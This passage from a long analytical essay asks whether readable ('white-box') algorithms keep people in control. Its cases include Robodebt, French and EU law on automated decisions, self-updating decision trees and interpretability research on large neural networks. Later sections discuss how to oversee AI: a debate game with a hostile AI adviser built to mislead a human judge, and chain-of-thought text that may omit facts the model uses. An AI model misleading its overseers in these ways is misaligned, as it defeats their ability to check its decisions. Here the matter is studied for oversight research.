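The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" oversight, which commonly includes officials understanding how the algorithm works. This comes closest to the white-box proposal. Green argues that transparency and explanations seem to make oversight worse, but he has less evidence on readable models than that suggests. He cites the apartment experiments for the claim that transparency makes errors harder to detect. Most of the other studies he cites on this point concern explanations added to a model's predictions.

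*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making (2025)*, a TechDispatch report from the EU's data protection supervisor, has the same limitation. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and chose worse when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. The result is a good reason to distrust simple explanations, but it doesn't show what the clinicians would have done with a model they could read in full.

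Green's other criticism applies to readable models too. He argues that a promise of human oversight makes a bad algorithm look safe and lets an agency's leaders blame the official who used it when the algorithm fails. His example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, the secret risk score. The court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and upheld the defendant's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence.

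He would have agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that officials can actually oversee it, and make adoption depend on public approval. Readable models are more useful in this kind of review than they are to a busy official, because experts have time to study a model before it affects anyone, as doctors and researchers did with the asthma rule.

### Robodebt

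Australia's Robodebt scheme is the hardest case for the view that readable rules keep people in control. The government used it from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Mortgage Business reports that the government claimed $1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people.

The central calculation needed no machine learning. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the person could receive a debt notice.

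Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then studies on benefits for the other half of the year and earns nothing. She reports this truthfully. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation makes it look as if she hid $1,000 in each fortnight when she earned nothing.

Seeing the mistake takes only basic arithmetic. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explains in The Conversation that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

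The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published its final report in July 2023. The commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings (2023)* calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

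People noticed the error, and some contested it successfully. Community Legal Centres Australia says that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases and several oversight agencies held inquiries while the scheme continued. A person who won at the tribunal could clear her own debt, but the government kept using the same calculation for everyone else. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

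*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four conditions that help explain the failure. An overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Reading a model provides some of those facts but doesn't meet the other three conditions. According to TechDispatch, Robodebt staff understood enough to override the debt notices and in theory had the power to do so. But their managers set targets for the number of notices, so many employees sent them out without checking them properly.

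Blaming all of this on the staff's intentions would be unfair, since they didn't set the targets. The Royal Commission also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, which were supposed to watch the government from outside. IDM quotes the commission's finding that removing people from the process at the outset was "a key factor in the harm it did". The commission recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

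The commission also had to reconstruct events from emails and briefing papers because direct evidence was scarce. Anyone could follow the calculation, but it was much harder to find out how officials came to adopt it and why they kept it.

Robodebt shows that a white-box law would have achieved little on its own, since income averaging would have passed any test of readability, though the case does not refute the second premise. The rule's simplicity probably helped its critics, who could explain the fault in a sentence without access to the government's computers. But the critics had no power to stop the scheme, and the people who did took more than four years to use it.

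### Whether people can control what they can't read

Some forms of control, such as an off switch, work even on a black box. Wiener objected that someone has to know when to use the switch, but people can sometimes know this from a rise in complaints or a strange pattern in the results, like the falling approval rate in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example.

The philosopher Alex John London makes a broader case for testing in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that when knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it often is in medicine, checking that a method is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it was effective. People seem to form trust in a similar way. In the experiment reported in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*,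 people's trust in an AI system depended more on seeing how its predictions turned out than on being able to interpret it.

The asthma rule is the best reply to London because an ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the error. Asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model scored better if it rated them as low risk. The model that Caruana and colleagues wanted to repair had the highest AUC of the five they compared.

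A defender of London could answer that this was the wrong test, because drugs are approved through controlled trials, not by looking at old records. In an equivalent trial, the model would decide whom to admit. That could have revealed the problem, but perhaps only through the deaths of asthmatic patients it sent home. The researchers in the 1990s did want to run a trial, and they kept the neural networks out of it because of this risk.

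Testing a model is a good substitute for reading it when the test closely resembles real use and failures do little harm, as with a spam filter. It is a poor substitute when past decisions shaped the records and the model will change those decisions, as with hospital admissions and loans.

### Whether human judgment is any more open

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Nobody can read a loan officer's brain, and the law usually accepts a human official's stated reasons even though they may not describe how she reached her decision. On this view, it is enough for an algorithm to provide reasons of the same kind.

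Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* (2022) that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations, including some in automated transport. One reason to agree is that people have a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong. Most people know that a tired driver may miss a stop sign, but few would guess that some stickers on the sign could make an image recognition system mistake it for a speed limit sign. Another reason is scale, since a biased model can harm every applicant at a bank, whereas a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants she sees.

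Even if the higher standard is right, the comparison with people weakens the second premise. Banks control their loan officers to a considerable extent by setting lending limits, auditing samples of decisions, hearing appeals and dismissing people who do the job badly. None of this requires reading the officer's mind, and most of it would work on a black box. The premise is therefore too strong if taken literally, but a weaker version still holds, which is that without reading a model, people will miss certain faults until someone gets hurt.

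### Whether reasons make learning pointless

Scott Robbins raises a different objection in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). Suppose a bank's model gives its reasons for refusing a loan. Robbins argues that these are useful only to someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable. But if the bank knows that, it can write the rules by hand and doesn't need machine learning. A general demand for explainable AI would therefore make AI redundant. He would instead require explanations for decisions that can do serious harm, whoever makes them, and not for low-risk uses.

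A bank can learn more from data about considerations it already accepts than the objection allows for. Its managers may agree that it is fair to ask about savings but not know whether to set the threshold at two months of repayments or six. Learning from data can find the threshold, and the managers can then check that nothing unacceptable was learned along with it.

People can also recognise a bad reason that they would never have thought to list. Before the pneumonia project, nobody had prohibited models from treating asthma as protective, yet the problem was obvious once people could read the model's rule. Robbins's argument is stronger where readers have no view of their own to check the model against. If a model predicts a disease from the level of a protein that doctors know nothing about, they can't tell from reading the model whether to accept the prediction. They can only test the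 model, as London advises.

### Contesting a rule and gaming it

A readable tree most clearly helps someone who wants to contest a decision. The applicant who earned $42,000, with one missed payment and one month's savings, can see from her path through the tree that the missed payment counted against her. If the bank recorded it by mistake, she knows what to dispute. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* argues that black boxes make this harder even when they come with explanations. Companies that want to protect their secrets have a reason to keep those explanations narrow, which can make them misleading.

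But an applicant who can read the tree can also cheat it. She could borrow enough from her sister to cover another month's repayments, put the money in her account on the day she applies, and return it a week later. The tree would then predict that she will repay, although she is no more likely to do so.

If enough people do this, the question about savings no longer helps predict who will default. In the bank's records, 8 of the 10 borrowers at the low-savings leaf defaulted, as did 1 of the 10 at the high-savings leaf. Suppose half of the low-savings group, including four who will default, move to the high-savings leaf by borrowing money for a day. That leaf now has 15 borrowers and 5 defaults, so its default rate rises from 10% to 33%. If the whole group moves, all 20 borrowers are at the same leaf, and its default rate is 45%.

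The handwritten spam filter from 2008 has the same weakness. A spammer who had read its code could evade its tests for accounts that post mostly links and never reply by posting three tweets without links, one of them a reply. Someone facing a black box would have to find this out by trial and error, which is slower but possible for anyone who can open new accounts and see which get through.

A bank can make its tree harder to game without making it harder to read. It could ask about average savings over the past six months, which an applicant can't change in a day, or rely more on facts from someone else, such as a credit agency's record of missed payments. Applicants can also respond to a published rule honestly. An applicant who saves for another month has a larger reserve if she loses her job, and the bank may be glad that its rule encouraged her.

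Another option is to show the full tree only to officials and auditors, and give each applicant just her own path. This protects the rule less than it seems to, because applicants can compare their paths and piece the tree together. It also keeps an applicant from checking how the bank treats everyone else. The bank could instead change its questions whenever people learn to get around them, but then its officials would have to read a new tree each time.

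## What "at all times" requires

A bank that changes its tree has to decide who reads the new version, and when. The white-box proposal asks for models that people can read at every moment, but reading does a different job at each of three moments:

- Before the bank starts using a tree, officials read all of it to decide whether to adopt it.
- When the tree decides a case, the loan officer and the applicant need the path for that case.
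- After an update, someone has to find out what has changed and decide whether to accept it.

The bank also has to keep its old trees. If an applicant complains in June about a refusal in March, the bank needs the March tree to show why it turned her down, because her application may follow a different path through the June tree or even be approved.

"At all times" is easy to satisfy with a fixed tree, because officials who have read it once know the rule until someone replaces it, but some trees change over time.

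### Trees that change while in use

Pedro Domingos and Geoff Hulten introduced the Hoeffding tree in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (2000), for data that arrive too fast to store. The program keeps growing the tree while people use it:

1. When the outcome of a case becomes known, send the case down the tree to a leaf.
2. Add it to the leaf's running counts, which record how often each answer to each possible question went with each outcome. Then discard the case.
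3. From time to time, compare the two best questions for that leaf. If the better one leads by more than a margin ε, replace the leaf with that question and two new leaves.

The margin is

ε = √(R² × ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of cases the leaf has counted, R is the range of the score (1 for entropy with two outcomes), and δ is the accepted chance of picking the wrong question. In the borrower data, the income question reduced entropy by 0.06 more than the missed-payments question did. With δ at one in ten million, ε is 0.28 after 100 borrowers, so the program waits. If the lead stays the same, it adds the income question after about 2,200 borrowers. (The formula comes from a theorem about averages, and a reduction in entropy isn't an average, so the real guarantee is looser than δ suggests.)

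Suppose the bank's officials approve the four-leaf borrower tree on 1 March and let it keep learning in this way. By May, enough higher earners with no missed payments have defaulted that the program replaces their leaf with a question about whether the applicant has ever lived in certain districts. The bank now refuses some people with clean records because of where they used to live. Anyone who opens the tree can see the new rule, but no official agreed to it. If the bank decides 200 applications a day and its officials reread the tree once a month, it could make 6,000 decisions under a rule nobody has looked at.

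The updates may also be lopsided. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a leaf that refuses everyone produces no new repayment data. New data can turn an approving leaf into a refusing one, but can't easily reverse the change.

In the original Hoeffding tree, a question stays in place once the program has added it. Hulten, Laurie Spencer and Domingos published a version in 2001 that grows alternative branches in the background and swaps them in when they predict recent cases better. This helps the bank when the economy changes, but an official can't assume that even the top of the tree is the same as it was last month.

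The bank can avoid the problem by separating learning from deciding. The program keeps learning and proposes a new tree, but the old one stays in force until an official has read and approved the changes. The bank then works with a slightly outdated tree. A few weeks' delay probably matters little for home loans, but it matters more for card fraud, where criminals may change their methods before the official approves the new tree.

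### Retraining an ordinary tree

A bank that retrains a fixed tree once a year at least knows when the rule changes, but the new tree may look nothing like the old one. Breiman reported in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

The tree built from the borrower data is just as fragile. CART split on income first because its weighted Gini impurity was 0.36, against 0.40 for missed payments. Seven low earners defaulted despite never having missed a payment. If three of them had repaid, the impurities would be 0.38 for income and 0.36 for missed payments, and CART would split on missed payments first. The new tree would also predict repayment for every low earner with no missed payments, where the old tree predicted default. Changing the outcomes of three borrowers in 100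 is enough to produce this new tree, and a year of new lending changes far more of the data than that.

Searching for the optimal tree doesn't remove the instability. When a trillion trees are nearly as good as the best, as in the defendant data, a few new cases can easily change which one is best.

An official who compares the two trees question by question may therefore be alarmed by differences that affect almost no one, or miss a difference that affects many people. It is better to run both trees on the same past applicants and look at the people whose results differ. The bank could also choose from the list of near-best trees the one that changes the fewest decisions, giving up a little accuracy so that its staff don't have to learn a new tree every year.

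### The French rule on self-revising algorithms

French law has a rule for a case almost exactly like the Hoeffding tree. In 2018, parliament passed a law that let public authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Senators challenged it before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution. They argued that "self-learning" algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so an authority would not know which rules had produced a decision and could not publish them beforehand, as it must with ordinary regulations.

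The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law but interpreted it narrowly. According to paragraph 69, an authority may let an algorithm assess someone's situation only under rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance. Paragraph 70 sets three conditions:

- The authority has to state that it used an algorithm, and explain the algorithm's main features to the person on request. If it can't do this without revealing a legally protected secret, the algorithm can't decide alone.
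- The person can appeal to the authority, which must then reconsider without relying only on the algorithm. If the case goes to court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The algorithm can't use sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

Under paragraph 71, the authority must have mastery of the algorithm and of how it evolves, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm treated their case. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision.

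A Hoeffding tree that applies its own changes fails this test, however easy it is to read, unless an official validates each change first. It is less clear whether an authority could validate the updating procedure once and then let it run. The phrase "defined in advance" suggests that it couldn't, since the authority would have approved a way of producing rules and not the rules themselves, but the decision doesn't address this directly.

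The decision doesn't require a tree either. A neural network with fixed weights doesn't revise its own rules, so the ban in paragraph 71 doesn't cover it. The authority would still have to explain in detail how the network treated each person.

The rule also applies only to public authorities, not to banks, and only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision. An authority that involves an official in the decision may be able to use a self-revising model.

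### What happens in practice

The Defender of Rights, an independent institution that handles complaints about French public services, examined how authorities follow these rules. Its *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) describes a complaint about Affelnet, a system that helps assign pupils to schools for the next stage of their education. Affelnet gives pupils points for factors such as grades and ranks them by their totals. By law, a regional director makes the decision with help from a committee.

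In 2021, the system rejected all of one pupil's choices. Her parents were astonished because she had good grades, and they asked for the information behind the decision. Her score sheet showed 0.000 for school assessments. The authority then corrected the mistake, but it could not show that the committee had played any part in the original decision. The Defender of Rights concluded that the system had decided alone, and suspected that the same was true for many other pupils.

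A points score is about as readable as a model can be, and the parents needed only a score sheet to find the error. But nobody in the administration had looked at it in time. Requiring a model to be "readable at all times" guarantees little unless someone is responsible for reading it.

University admissions raise a similar doubt. French universities may use an algorithm to rank applicants, as long as an admissions board also assesses the applications. In 2018, one Paris university received 14,777 applications for its law degree. Boards have about a month to examine applications, so this one would have had to assess roughly 490 a day, including weekends. The Defender of Rights sees a large gap between the law and what happens in practice, though it doesn't blame the boards, whose task is partly impossible.

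This gap lets an authority avoid the rule in paragraph 71 by calling a decision "partly automated". The report suggests two ways to close it. One is to specify what an official must do for their involvement to count. The other is to treat a decision as fully automated if the algorithm's output is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision by itself, even if an official confirms it. The Defender of Rights also thinks the limit on self-revising algorithms could extend to partly automated decisions. People can already ask for the parameters that an algorithm applied to them and the weight of each, but an authority may be unable to supply these for a machine-learning model.

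Authorities with more than 50 staff must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. Some observers call this duty a "dead letter", and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The commission on access to documents refused a request for the model that the national family allowance fund uses to choose whom to inspect, because people could use the variables and weights to avoid inspection. It did approve the release of models no longer in use. Researchers can study those for bias but can't learn from them which rule applies today.

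### An explanation without the algorithm

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives applicants a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. An Austrian court ruled that the agency owed her this information, and a dispute over what that meant in practice then reached the EU's highest court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling of 27 February 2025 in the case, C-203/22.

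The facts of the case are a good argument for openness. According to the judgment on BAILII, the agency told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had led to a refusal. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

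The Court of Justice instead held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data in a concise, easily understood form. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it. The court added that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

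According to the judgment in BAILII, the explanation is meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. This is why the court cared more about what the customer could understand than about whether she received the model.

A black box could pass this test. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to reject the applicant with a $42,000 income, one missed payment and one month's savings. The bank lists the data it used, reruns the network with altered figures, and tells her that she would have been approved with either two months' savings or no missed payment, but that earning $10,000 more would have made no difference. A court could well accept this, although nobody at the bank can follow the network's calculation.

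A published tree could fail to meet the requirement. The bank might post a tree with 705,432 leaves on its website, or a small one with questions like "util_6m > 0.83?", and tell her to find her own path. It might also publish the current tree when an earlier version decided her case, so she wouldn't learn which rules the bank had applied. A short path in plain words should pass easily, so a small tree remains the simplest way to comply, but the bank has to write the explanation as well as publish the tree.

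The ruling therefore gives little support to the idea that only readable models are acceptable. It does support a modest version of "at all times", since a bank that has overwritten the rule it applied in March can't explain that rule. The expert's list of comparable scores would be even harder to produce for a model that updates itself, because scores from a few weeks earlier might come from a different rule.

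The answer is also of limited use to the applicant. She may learn that two months' savings would have been enough, spend half a year saving, and find that the bank's tree now requires three. The explanation was true of the decision she received, but to plan ahead she would need a promise that the rule will stay the same for a while, and the judgment doesn't give her one.

A few months earlier, the Defender of Rights had similarly found that access to an algorithm isn't enough for someone to understand a result. It recommended tools that let people change their own details, such as age, and see how that affects the result. Such a tool would work for a tree or a network, though it would also make either one easier to game.

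### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in credit, education and public benefits. According to the Defender of Rights' summary, Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

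None of this requires a white box. A bank could try to meet Article 13 with a black box, good instructions and a post-hoc explanation.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86*). It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so someone refused by an algorithm alone would normally use the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when an official makes the decision but relies mainly on the system's output.

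Published accounts disagree about when these duties begin, partly because the EU changed the dates in July 2026, days before many of them were due to apply. The official text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight for high-risk uses such as credit and education | 2 December 2027 |
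| The same for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance by high-risk systems already in use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date unchanged. The duty in the first row therefore took effect on schedule. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it covers systems of any risk level that deal directly with people, such as chatbots, unless it is obvious that a machine is involved. It requires that users be told they are dealing with a machine, but not how the machine decides.

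It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows it in Chapter IX of the Act, and the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed until December 2027. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would have to persuade a court that the right can apply before the rules that define its scope.

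The Act also treats updates differently from the French decision. A high-risk system has to pass an assessment before it goes on the market, and again after any substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that changes to a system that goes on learning don't count as a substantial modification if the developer determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. The binding rule, *Article 43.4*, also requires the developer to describe the changes in the technical documentation.

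A Hoeffding tree might qualify if its developer specified which questions it may add, how many leaves it may have, and how far its accuracy may fall. Nobody would have to approve each new question. This is a reasonable way to supervise a product meant to adapt, but it gives people less control than France requires, because they approve a range of possible rules and may never read the ones in use. A French authority that based its decisions solely on such a tree would still need to validate each change, or at least be able to argue that its earlier approval was enough.

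Under the European Union's new rules, a high-risk system that a private bank puts into service before December 2027 comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. It is unclear whether continually adding questions to a decision tree counts as such a change. The exemption for planned changes doesn't settle this, because it depends on an assessment that the older tree never had to pass.

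## Whether the proposal can reach large neural networks

A bank that finds these duties too heavy can go back to a small tree and leave it unchanged for years, but the maker of a chatbot or a coding agent can't. The most capable AI systems are neural networks with billions of weights, and they work on text and images, where small trees do badly.

Many networks can be converted exactly into trees. In a common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is above zero, or zero otherwise. A tree can test in turn whether each unit's total is above zero. Once all the results are known, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum, which can be placed at the leaf. For a network with two units, the tree has up to four leaves and always gives the same output as the network. With 300 units, the limit is 2³⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the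 observable universe. Many combinations of results never occur, so the real tree may be smaller, but nobody could read it. Its tests would also involve mixtures of features, like the earlier question about "component 3".

### Whether black boxes were avoidable

Some AI safety researchers think the field neglected a better way to build AI. They contrast training with ordinary engineering. Engineers divide a large program into parts and describe each part briefly but accurately, so that others can use it without looking inside. Someone who uses a database needs to know that it stores rows in tables, but not how it arranges them in memory. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well, whether or not people can describe the network's parts.

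One example is a network that sorts lists of numbers. It may pass millions of tests, but nobody can be sure what it does with longer lists or larger numbers than those tested. Someone who reads an ordinary sorting program can work out why it handles lists of any length. On this view, a general AI would be vastly longer than a sorting program, but people could still build it from parts they understand. Very few researchers have tried, so the lack of results is only weak evidence that it can't work.

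Rudin's models are like a hammer, which people understand on sight. Under this looser standard, a complex AI might be acceptable even if it needs a manual, as a 3D printer does, provided its designers built it so that an accurate manual could exist. But it is hard to check that a manual is accurate, and an automated search for pairs of models and manuals could easily find one that convinces people and is wrong.

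*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that there is probably no substantially more readable alternative to these matrices, the grids of numbers that hold a neural network's weights. The essay points out that every known form of general intelligence, animal or machine, consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Researchers spent decades on specialised programs for translation, speech and vision, and neural networks overtook them within a few years. Today's networks are also the easiest systems of this kind to study. Anyone with a network's file can read or change any weight, whereas brain cells fire at irregular times and measuring the strength of one connection takes a great deal of work.

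The essay's main argument is that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. A model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 has to represent an enormous amount about the world, whatever form the model takes. Two programs might recognise objects in photographs equally well, one a network with 100 million weights and the other five million lines of ordinary code containing a million variables with meaningless names. At five seconds a line, reading the code once would take about 7,000 hours, and the reader would probably understand little of it. Careful naming would help only partly, since many of the visual differences between thousands of kinds of object have no names.

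Defenders of readable designs reply that code is still easier to analyse, because a computer can prove things about it. That helps only if someone can state exactly what the program should do, which is easy for sorting a list but which nobody has done for recognising a photograph of a chair.

Chess is a mixed precedent. For decades, chess programs judged positions with handwritten rules and played very well. Neural networks then replaced those rules because the networks judged positions better. The handwritten rules might have kept improving with more work, but they would have had to catch up with a method that needed much less human insight.

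The argument from subject matter explains why a general AI has to be big, but not why it has to be tangled. An encyclopedia is also too long to read, yet its facts about France are mostly in one place. Networks can be harder to follow than their task requires. One small network learned to do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2, by combining waves, although one line of code can do the same thing. This shows that training won't necessarily find a readable solution when one exists. It doesn't show that a language model could be equally simple, because clock arithmetic requires no knowledge of the world.

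### Judging decisions without reading the model

Muehlhauser's question about 100,000 rules suggested that people might settle for reliable answers about a model too large to read. In *Advisor games*, Christiano tries to make a similar standard precise. He asks whether developers can make learned reasoning understandable without making the system much less powerful. By his definition, people understand a system's decisions if they can tell good ones from bad ones using explanations alone. An image recognition program would pass if its explanations could convince a blind person that its answers were correct.

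He turns this into a game with two AI advisers and a human judge. One adviser tries to help the judge decide well and the other tries to make the judge decide badly, but the judge doesn't know which is which. In a medical version, each adviser argues for a different diagnosis, cites past patients and attacks the other's reasoning. A solution has to give the judge good results against any hostile adviser that researchers can build.

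Christiano also found a serious flaw. Suppose the helpful adviser always uses the same trillion-step algorithm, which the judge trusts. When the advisers disagree about its answer, the judge asks both what the calculation looked like halfway through. If they agree on that, the dispute is about the second half, and otherwise it is about the first. After about 40 halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The judge now knows who ran the algorithm correctly but has learned nothing about whether its answer is good.

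Christiano suggests several ways to rule this out, such as not telling the judge which algorithm the helpful adviser uses, but finds none of them very satisfactory. The test is still a useful check on the white-box proposal, because a tree doesn't automatically pass it. An applicant can follow every question in the tree to a refusal and still be unable to tell whether the refusal was a good decision.

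### Smaller parts and trees on top

*Neural net / decision tree hybrids* proposes dividing a large network into modules small enough for experts to inspect. It builds on earlier work in which researchers understood a piece of an image network well enough to rebuild it by hand. That piece had about 50,000 weights, and the essay assumes researchers will soon be able to do the same with 500,000. A future network with 3 × 10¹⁴ weights would make 600 million pieces of that size, far too many to inspect. The hope is therefore to compress the network to about 500,000 modules of 500,000 weights each, with a small loss in performance.

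That would shrink the network to less than a thousandth of its original size, and nobody has shown this is possible. Even if it is, an expert who needed one working day per module would take more than 2,000 years to inspect them all, and would then have to work out how the modules affect one another.

A more modest method changes only the end of the network. *NBDT* (2020), short for neural-backed decision trees, applies it to photographs:

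1. Train an image network. Its last layer has a list of weights for each kind of object, which it uses to score how well the image fits.
2. Group the kinds of object whose lists are most alike, then group the groups, until they form one tree.
3. Run a new image through the earlier layers as usual, then send it down the tree, choosing the better-matching branch at each fork.
4. Look at which images go each way, and name the fork accordingly, for example "animal or vehicle?"

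On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, these trees were right 76.60% of the time, within 0.6 percentage points of EfficientNet, an ordinary network, and about 15 points better than the strongest earlier tree-based method. On two smaller image collections, they came within 0.15 points of the original network. They also did better than a classic decision tree that used the same network's features, so putting an ordinary tree after a network isn't the best way to combine the two.

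The accuracy is impressive, but most of the computation still happens inside the network. If the network used snow in the background to identify huskies, the path might be "animal, dog, husky", with no sign that snow played a part. The names of the forks are also people's guesses about what separates the images. An auditor can learn how the network groups objects, and perhaps at which fork it went wrong, but not what in the photograph caused the mistake.

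### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to reduce the number of connections throughout the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights forced to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. For several simple tasks, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining part, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. When they removed the circuit and kept everything else, performance on the task fell sharply.

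This is direct evidence against a strong version of the argument from subject matter. Two models can predict text about equally well even when one is much easier for people to trace. But the evidence concerns simple behaviours and doesn't show that a frontier model could be sparse without losing much of its ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In an ordinary network, one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so its function may have no short description. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had their own explanations, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially explained, which raises the share of explained weights but adds little to the reader's understanding of what the model does. Even explaining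 every weight might not be enough to understand the model, as with the entries in Thompson's chess table.

Most models that people want to understand are already trained and are not sparse. For these, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes training a sparse model alongside the existing one, with "bridges" that translate between the internal numbers of the two. A computation can then switch between the two models' layers and still predict text well. If this works on large models, researchers could find a circuit in the sparse model and look for its counterpart in the original. But the sparse model would be a kind of surrogate, so researchers would have to check that the original works the same way.

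### Black boxes that write readable programs

VIPER used a network to produce a tree, and a language model can similarly produce ordinary code. *Neural net / decision tree hybrids* suggests using only the programs that people fully understand and never letting the black box act directly on the world. People wouldn't need to know how the model came up with a program, because they could judge the program itself.

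The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. One result was a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has spare processor capacity, or the reverse, so the rule scores how well each job fits the machine's remaining memory and processor capacity. Google reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

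Google chose this rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The rule performed better, and engineers could also read it, debug it, predict its behavior and deploy it easily. This is close to the ideal case for the white-box proposal, because Google gave up no accuracy to get a readable rule. But the task suited the method, because the rule needs only a few numbers and Google could measure how well each version used its machines. A bank couldn't measure a lending rule as well, because it has no repayment data for the applicants it refused.

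Readable programs also help less when there are too many to read. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that a team of AI agents analysed Google's data centres and applied changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory. The model behind them can write up to a million tokens, or pieces of words, in a single response, up from a previous limit of 64,000. If an agent spent 300,000 tokens on code, at ten tokens a line, it would write 30,000 lines. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need 100 hours to read them, and the agent could write several more programs in that time.

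At that point, people will be tempted to run some tests, read a summary and accept the code. If they do, nobody will have inspected the code, even though every line is readable. Weizenbaum described this problem in 1976, but an AI agent could create it in an afternoon.

A company could use only as much code as its staff can review, and give up whatever the rest would have done. It could have a second AI check the first one's work, but then people would have to trust the second AI. Proofs are better where they are available. If people can state exactly what a program must do, a computer can confirm that the program always does it, and nobody has to read the code. People still have to read the statement, though, and no one knows how to write one for "treat applicants fairly".

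### Reasoning in words

Many recent language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, as a "chain of thought", before they answer. Like a path through a decision tree, this text lets anyone read how the model seems to get from the question to the answer. If it showed exactly how the model reached its answer, as a path through a tree does, the largest networks would already be white boxes.

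The text shows only part of the computation, however. To write each token, a language model passes numbers through all its layers, and only the resulting token appears in the text. That token then becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text does affect the answer, much as notes on scratch paper help someone with a long sum. But the model can also use facts that it never writes down. In a decision tree, by contrast, the path includes every feature that the tree used to reach its decision.

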